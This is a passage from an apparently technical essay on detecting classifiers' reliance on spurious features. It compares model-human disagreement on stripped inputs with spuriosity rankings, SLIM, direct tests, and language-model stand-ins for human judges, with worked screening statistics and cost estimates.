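The methods did much worse where a spurious link was broken. The CelebA group is blond men, and models that rely on gender often label them "not blond". If all the models do this, they confidently agree on the wrong label. In the CheXpert group, which is X-rays of ill female patients, the models that agreed most with others tended to be less accurate. The last method did better than the rest, but it fell to 0.32 on ImageNet-V2, an ordinary set of new photographs on which agreement between models scored 0.996.

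To check whether spurious links caused the failures, Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods to single classes of PACS, where no strong spurious link separates the groups. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation, although PACS differs from the other datasets in many ways. The good results on NICO++ also show that new backgrounds alone don't make these methods fail. The failures seem to occur when the background, or some other cue, is strongly tied to the label.

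Human judgments might help here because people don't share the models' training data. A person who sees a blond man, for example, will call his hair blond. But when people judge complete new images, they are labeling them, and researchers can use those labels to measure the model's accuracy directly. Disagreement on stripped inputs is therefore useful only if it predicts failure before the new images exist. That requires people to judge remnants of the old images, where they may rely on the same cue as the models.

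Researchers could also predict failure by measuring which features a model tends to rely on. For example, they could train it on pictures in which all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, then show it cows on sand to see whether it classifies them by the animal or the background. After testing many pairs of features this way, they could estimate each feature's strength, much as chess ratings are estimated from games. If the background is much stronger than the animal, the model will probably rely on the background whenever both predict the label equally well in the training data. This method needs no human judges, but someone has to suspect the background first. The strengths might also differ between models or training methods.

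### A study that would settle the matter

The study would need models that rely on a spurious feature to different degrees, which researchers can produce by controlling the training data. They could paste cows and camels onto backgrounds so that grass goes with cows in 50, 75, 90 or 99 percent of the pictures, then train several network architectures on each version from different random starting points.

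Grass alone isn't enough, because people may guess "cow" from it too. The study should also plant a faint pattern that people can't see, and for each cue it should include new data in which the link breaks and new data in which it holds:

| Cue | Link breaks on new data | Link holds on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, from which people can guess the label | Disagreement may miss the failure | No warning needed |
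| Faint pattern, which people can't use | Disagreement should warn | Disagreement may give a false alarm |

Without the right-hand column, a test that sounded the alarm for every model would look perfect.

Next, before anyone tests the models on new data, people and models would see the same remnants, selected and presented under the fair conditions set out earlier. Let f(yᵢ | rᵢ) be a model's confidence in the label yᵢ when it sees remnant rᵢ, and h(yᵢ | rᵢ) people's average confidence in it. Researchers would calculate two scores for each model, one for each direction of disagreement:

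D⁺ = (1/n) Σ max(0, f(yᵢ | rᵢ) − h(yᵢ | rᵢ))

D⁻ = (1/n) Σ max(0, h(yᵢ | rᵢ) − f(yᵢ | rᵢ))

D⁺ is high if the model is confident where people aren't, and D⁻ is high if people recognize what the model can't. If the model is 95 percent confident in the label "cow" when shown only grass, and people are 50 percent confident, that remnant adds 0.45 to the sum for D⁺.

To measure failure, researchers would place the same animals on matching and mismatching backgrounds. The loss L is the model's accuracy when the link holds minus its accuracy when it breaks. Because the animals are the same, differences in how hard they are to recognize mostly cancel out. The final step is to fit

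L = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M + b₃D⁺ + b₄D⁻ + error,

where A is the model's accuracy on familiar data and M is its agreement with other models. Disagreement with people is useful if D⁺ and D⁻ improve the prediction for models that were not used to fit the equation, preferably models of a different design. If they add nothing once A and M are known, researchers don't need the human judges.

Some of the networks should also be trained with input dropout, or given extra training to be unsure about remnants. Both methods may change only how a network reacts to missing pixels. If D⁺ falls for these networks while L stays the same, a low D⁺ can't be trusted after this kind of training.

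The number of models also matters. Suppose the correlation between disagreement and loss is 0.3. With 12 models, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.75, which is too wide to show whether a link exists. With 100 models, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.47, enough to show that a link exists but not that it is strong. Networks that differ only in their random starting points are not fully independent, so the real interval would be wider.

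Planted features may be cruder than natural ones, so researchers should repeat the test with existing models and natural shifts, such as photos from wildlife cameras at new sites. They would have to choose the groups to test in advance, because if they searched the results afterward, they could find a group that fits almost any theory.

Models A and B from the beginning respond identically to grass alone, so they have the same D⁺, and both detect a cow in the empty meadow. Model B has a higher D⁻ because it can't recognize the cow by itself, and only Model B misses the cow on the beach. If real networks behave the same way, D⁺ should predict which models detect things that aren't there, and D⁻ should predict which ones miss familiar things in new places.

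## Could disagreement work as a cheap early warning?

Even an imprecise signal can help identify models that deserve a closer look. No study appears to have measured how often a screening test based on disagreement would be right, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a developer has 100 models, and 20 of them rely on a spurious feature that will cause serious errors on new data. The test flags 80 percent of these 20 and wrongly flags 30 percent of the other 80. It therefore flags 16 + 24 = 40 models, and only 16 of them (40 percent) have the problem. Of the 60 models that pass, 4 also have the problem.

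Before the test, each model had a 20 percent chance of having the problem. Afterwards, the chance is 40 percent for a flagged model and about 7 percent for one that passed. The test is useful, but a developer who rejected every flagged model would discard 24 good ones.

The result depends heavily on how common the problem is. If a share p of the models has it, and the test flags a share s of those and a share w of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is

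p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·w).

With the same test, only 12 percent of flags would be right if 5 models in 100 had the problem, but 80 percent would be right if 60 did. A flag is therefore more likely to be right when there is already reason for suspicion, such as a dataset with known shortcuts.

The wrong-flag rate may also be higher than 30 percent. Carter and colleagues found baffling remnants even in networks that were more robust than usual. A test that flagged every model with such remnants might flag all 100, and only 20 percent of the flags would be right, no better than picking models at random. The developer needs a cutoff for how much disagreement is too much, and can set one only by using models whose weaknesses are already known.

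### Adding a second check

The developer can check the flagged models by editing complete inputs, for example changing the background behind a cow. Suppose this check detects the problem in 75 percent of the flagged models that have it and falsely detects it in 12.5 percent of those that don't.

| Procedure | Models flagged at the end | Flags that are right | Harmful models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
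| Disagreement only | 40 | 16 (40%) | 4 |
| Disagreement, then edited inputs | 15 | 12 (80%) | 8 |
| Edited inputs for all 100 models | 25 | 15 (60%) | 5 |

The second check doubles the share of flags that are correct, but the two tests together miss 8 of the 20 harmful models. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the models are used for. A missed shortcut in a medical classifier could do much more harm than a few unnecessary checks.

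Screening first avoids 60 of the 100 expensive checks. If screening costs a per model and the second check costs b, screening first costs 100a + 40b, compared with 100b for checking everything. It saves money only if a is less than 0.6b, and here it also misses three more harmful models than checking everything would. Screening's other advantage is that the remnants may suggest what to edit.

The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. This is plausible if the second test uses edited inputs, since editing premises showed that a RoBERTa model mostly used the premise, even though a hypothesis-only baseline had given reason to suspect otherwise. It is less plausible if the second test also uses masked inputs, because a model that reacts oddly to masks may fail both. If the second test repeated half of the 24 false alarms, only 12 of the 24 final flags would be right.

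The second check can also be automatic. Haraguchi and colleagues reported a word as a shortcut only if the model usually gave the associated answer when the word appeared in new data, that answer was right more than 70 percent of the time in familiar data, and the F1 score on new examples with the word was more than 5 points below the overall score. This check needs no human judges, who they say are slow and can mistake sensible reasoning for irrational reasoning. But it needs labeled new data, and a developer who has such data can measure the drop in accuracy directly, although the method also identifies a word that may be responsible for the drop.

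### What would it cost?

Computing the remnants takes little computation for a small classifier but can take a lot for a large model. Without gradients, reducing a 20-word question may take 20 runs of the model to choose the first word to delete, 19 to choose the second, and so on, up to 210 in all. A thousand such questions could take 210,000 runs. Developers who use a model over the internet often can't see its gradients, and may have to ask each question several times to estimate the model's confidence.

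In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) use a simpler procedure for images. Their vision transformers divide each picture into 196 square patches. They remove one patch at a time and record how much the model's confidence falls, so each picture takes 197 runs, including one for the complete picture. Because a transformer can process any number of patches, they can leave a patch out entirely instead of blanking it out, which would show the model an unfamiliar gray square.

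Kang and colleagues then compare the patches inside and outside a box that people have already drawn around the object. If removing the most important patch outside the box lowers confidence by 0.3, and removing the most important one inside lowers it by 0.1, the score is 0.3/0.1, or 3. A score above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. They acknowledge that the box can be wrong or leave out something relevant. Removing single patches can also miss redundant evidence, since the confidence of a model that relies on grass will barely fall when one patch of grass is removed.

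The human judgments in a disagreement test may be cheap to collect. Crowd workers in *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024) took between 4.5 and 7.9 seconds to answer simple questions about pictures, and workers for *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) earned about $8 an hour. At that wage, if five people each judged 100 remnants at 5 seconds apiece, one model would take 42 minutes of work and cost less than $6, and 100 models would cost about $560. A fair comparison also requires random remnants and ones chosen by people, which would roughly triple the time and cost. Asking people to report their confidence would take extra time, and radiologists would cost far more than crowd workers.

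The larger problem is that researchers have to repeat the work for every model. Each network's search keeps different pixels, so people's answers about one network's remnants can't be reused for the next, but a single bounding box can be used to test any number of models.

All the judges being compared also need an "I cannot tell" option. Hong and Roth required people to predict GPT-4's answers even when they had no idea, but let the model judges decline and counted that as an error. This exaggerated how much explanations improved the model judges' predictions. For one set of questions, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 48 to 81 percent, mainly because it attempted 91 percent of the questions instead of 57 percent. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84 to 88 percent.

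### Judging features once for many models

Judging features of the dataset instead of each model's remnants makes better use of people's time. Moayeri and colleagues did this for ImageNet. They used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, since people find the internal features of such networks easier to interpret, and found the five features that contributed most to each of the 1,000 classes. For each feature, workers saw the five pictures in the class that activated it most, with the relevant areas highlighted, and said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

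This gave 5,000 class-feature pairs. Of these, 630 were spurious, and they were spread over 357 classes. An earlier study had already covered 232 classes. For the rest, 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each at 10 cents per task. That comes to roughly $1,900 and 240 hours for a dataset with about 1,300 training pictures per class.

Once people have labeled the features, a program can rank all the pictures in a class by spuriosity, the average strength of the class's spurious features:

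spuriosity(x) = (1/|S|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here S is the set of spurious features for the class, rᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in picture x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that strength within the class. Pictures of otters in water rank higher than pictures of otters on land. The difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test pictures in each class shows how much worse a model does when the usual cue is missing.

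All 89 models that Moayeri and colleagues tested did worse without the cues, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Some of that gap may arise because unusual pictures are harder for other reasons. The classes with large gaps were also mostly the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. So for models trained on the same data, identifying the affected classes may be more useful than deciding which model to distrust.

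Moayeri and colleagues also used the ranking to repair five models, retraining only the last layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures in each class. This reduced the gap to less than 5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. However, the method finds only some spurious features, and it occasionally gives the opposite result. Models were 54 points less accurate on the highest-ranked pictures of car wheels, because those pictures also showed a car and the models often labeled them as cars.

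Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) needed even less labor in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. One machine learning researcher looked at ten candidate features per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

SLIM uses people's judgments of a model's attention to choose training data. A program makes a heatmap for each picture, showing which areas influenced the model's answer, and groups pictures with similar content and similar heatmaps. A person looks at one typical picture per group and says whether the model's attention is on the right thing. The program extends these answers to similar pictures, discards the pictures where the attention is probably wrong, and selects a balanced set for training a new model.

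The table compares SLIM with ordinary training and with GDRO, which needs a label for the spurious feature in every training picture. The last three columns give accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, such as water birds on land.

| Dataset | Pictures people judged | Share of training set | Ordinary training | SLIM | GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 120 | 2.5% | 62.6 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
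| CelebA (hair color) | 200 | 0.12% | 47.7 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| ISIC (skin cancer) | 120 | 0.7% | 56.7 | 79.1 | 66.8 |
| NICO (objects in varied settings) | 40 | 1.8% | 11.9 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-9 | 180 | 0.4% | 55.3 | 68.1 | not applicable |

At 4.5 seconds per picture, one person could do the judging for Waterbirds in nine minutes. Workers also agreed more on the questions about attention. On NICO, the most common answer to these accounted for 95 percent of responses, compared with 70 percent when workers had to name the spurious feature.

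These budgets probably leave out some of the work required. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 89.1 percent when the new training set was a tenth the size of the original, but 82.3 percent when it was slightly larger. A developer would probably need test pictures with labeled groups to find the best size. SLIM also depends on heatmaps, which can highlight a hospital tag even when the model doesn't rely on it. Xuan and colleagues say SLIM overlooks features that don't occupy a particular area, such as color and lighting.

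### Can a language model stand in for people?

If a language model could answer for people, judging the remnants would need almost no human labor, but measured agreement between models and people varies a lot by task. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other when predicting a model's answers from its explanations. In Hong and Roth's experiment, agreement was about 60 percent overall but varied widely by type of question. With explanations, the weaker judge matched people on 82 percent of the questions with added facts but on only 30 percent of those with a reversed assumption.

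*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test takes at least three human answers per item, replaces one at random with the model's answer, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement grows by no more than a tenth. For example, if the human agreement score is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough to decide. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

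This test is hard to apply to remnants. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2, and people who can't identify a remnant may agree only that they can't tell. Suppose people and a model each answer "cannot tell" for a random 90 percent of remnants and "cow" for the rest. They will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, but their corrected agreement will be zero. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement exceeded corrected agreement by 33 to 41 points for all 21 model judges tested. Mixing complete inputs with the remnants would make the test more informative, because people could agree on what the complete inputs show.

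The disagreement test works because people lack the model's shortcuts. A stand-in for people can share those shortcuts even if it usually matches people's answers. If the tested model predicts "cow" with 95 percent confidence when shown only grass, and the stand-in does the same, the test gives no warning.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this when language models stood in for people in simulatability tests. Each stand-in had to predict a classifier's outputs on a set of texts, half of which the classifier had labeled wrongly. A stand-in that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70 percent when given only a description of the task and the class names. To reach 70 percent, they had to predict the classifier's wrong label on at least 40 percent of the texts it mislabeled.

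Asking the stand-in to imitate the classifier didn't improve its predictions and generally made them worse. Similarly, a language model asked how a person would interpret some grass may just report its own interpretation.

Models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes those models shared with the grading model counted as correct.

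Adding more stand-ins may therefore help less than expected. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

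n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is only 1.4 for these three. Errors of leading models and of small open-weight models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so a small model might be a better stand-in for people when the tested model is a leading one. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and none of these experiments used remnants.

In the screening example, suppose the stand-in shares a shortcut with 8 of the 16 harmful models that people would have caught. The test then catches only the other 8. If it still raises 24 false alarms, only a quarter of its flags are correct, and 12 of the 68 models that pass are harmful. There could be fewer false alarms, though, because a capable stand-in can also work out legitimate answers from very little evidence.

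A stand-in could still reduce the work by picking out the remnants on which it disagrees with the tested model. People would also have to judge a random sample of the remnants on which the two agree, because any shortcuts they share would be hidden there. Developers should try the stand-in on models with planted shortcuts before relying on it, since good average agreement can hide failure on the few remnants that matter.

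### Passing the test without fixing the model

If models have to pass a disagreement test, developers may train them to pass it, for example by teaching them to report low confidence whenever most of a picture is blank. Model B could pass this way and still fail to recognize the cow on the beach.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, since training for high entropy on remnants may have the same effect. Suppose such training becomes common, and the test now catches only 20 percent of the harmful models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If 20 of 100 models are harmful, the test flags 4 of them and 8 of the others. Of the 88 models that pass, 16 are harmful, so passing the test lowers the chance that a model is harmful only from 20 to 18 percent.

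Tests that compare explanations with human reasons have a similar weakness, because training on human rationales can triple a model's agreement with them without making it more accurate on new data. Scores that measure how well explanations help an observer predict the model's output can also be misleading. Poché and colleagues hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" so that stand-in observers would have to learn from the explanations. The best-scoring explanations revealed which name belonged to which label, which helped the stand-ins predict "surgeon" but gave no information about how the classifier recognizes one.

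Testers can make gaming harder by keeping the stripping method secret or changing it between tests. Testing on complete, natural inputs is a more reliable defense because they contain no masks for a model to detect. To pass a varied set of them, a model has to answer correctly on the kind of data it will encounter in use.

### When is a direct test better?

If someone already suspects a particular feature, a direct test is usually better because it shows what the model does with a complete input, without anyone having to interpret fragments.

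Neuhaus and colleagues built such a test from real photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The test has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. For the bird feeder, the score is the probability that a model is more confident in "hummingbird" for a random hummingbird picture than for a random feeder picture. The scores are averaged over all the features, and a perfect score is 1. ConvNeXt-L, a standard network, scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders.

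These photographs are real versions of the empty meadow, while the low-ranked pictures from Moayeri and colleagues are closer to the cow on the beach. A developer needs both kinds of picture to find both kinds of error. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that misled at least two of four networks, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary picture of a bird feeder would fool a model.

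Disagreement on remnants is more useful when nobody knows which features to suspect, or when new data are hard to collect, as with a rare disease. In those cases, it works best as a way to find features to test. If a remnant contains a ruler or a patch of snow, the tester can change that feature in complete pictures.

A disagreement test may be most useful for patterns that people can't see. Spuriosity rankings and SLIM both need people to recognize what a feature or a heatmap shows, so they are likely to miss a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. A disagreement test could still flag a model that relies on one. But the tester couldn't name the pattern, might not be able to edit it, and would need new data to tell whether it was a harmful shortcut or a useful signal.
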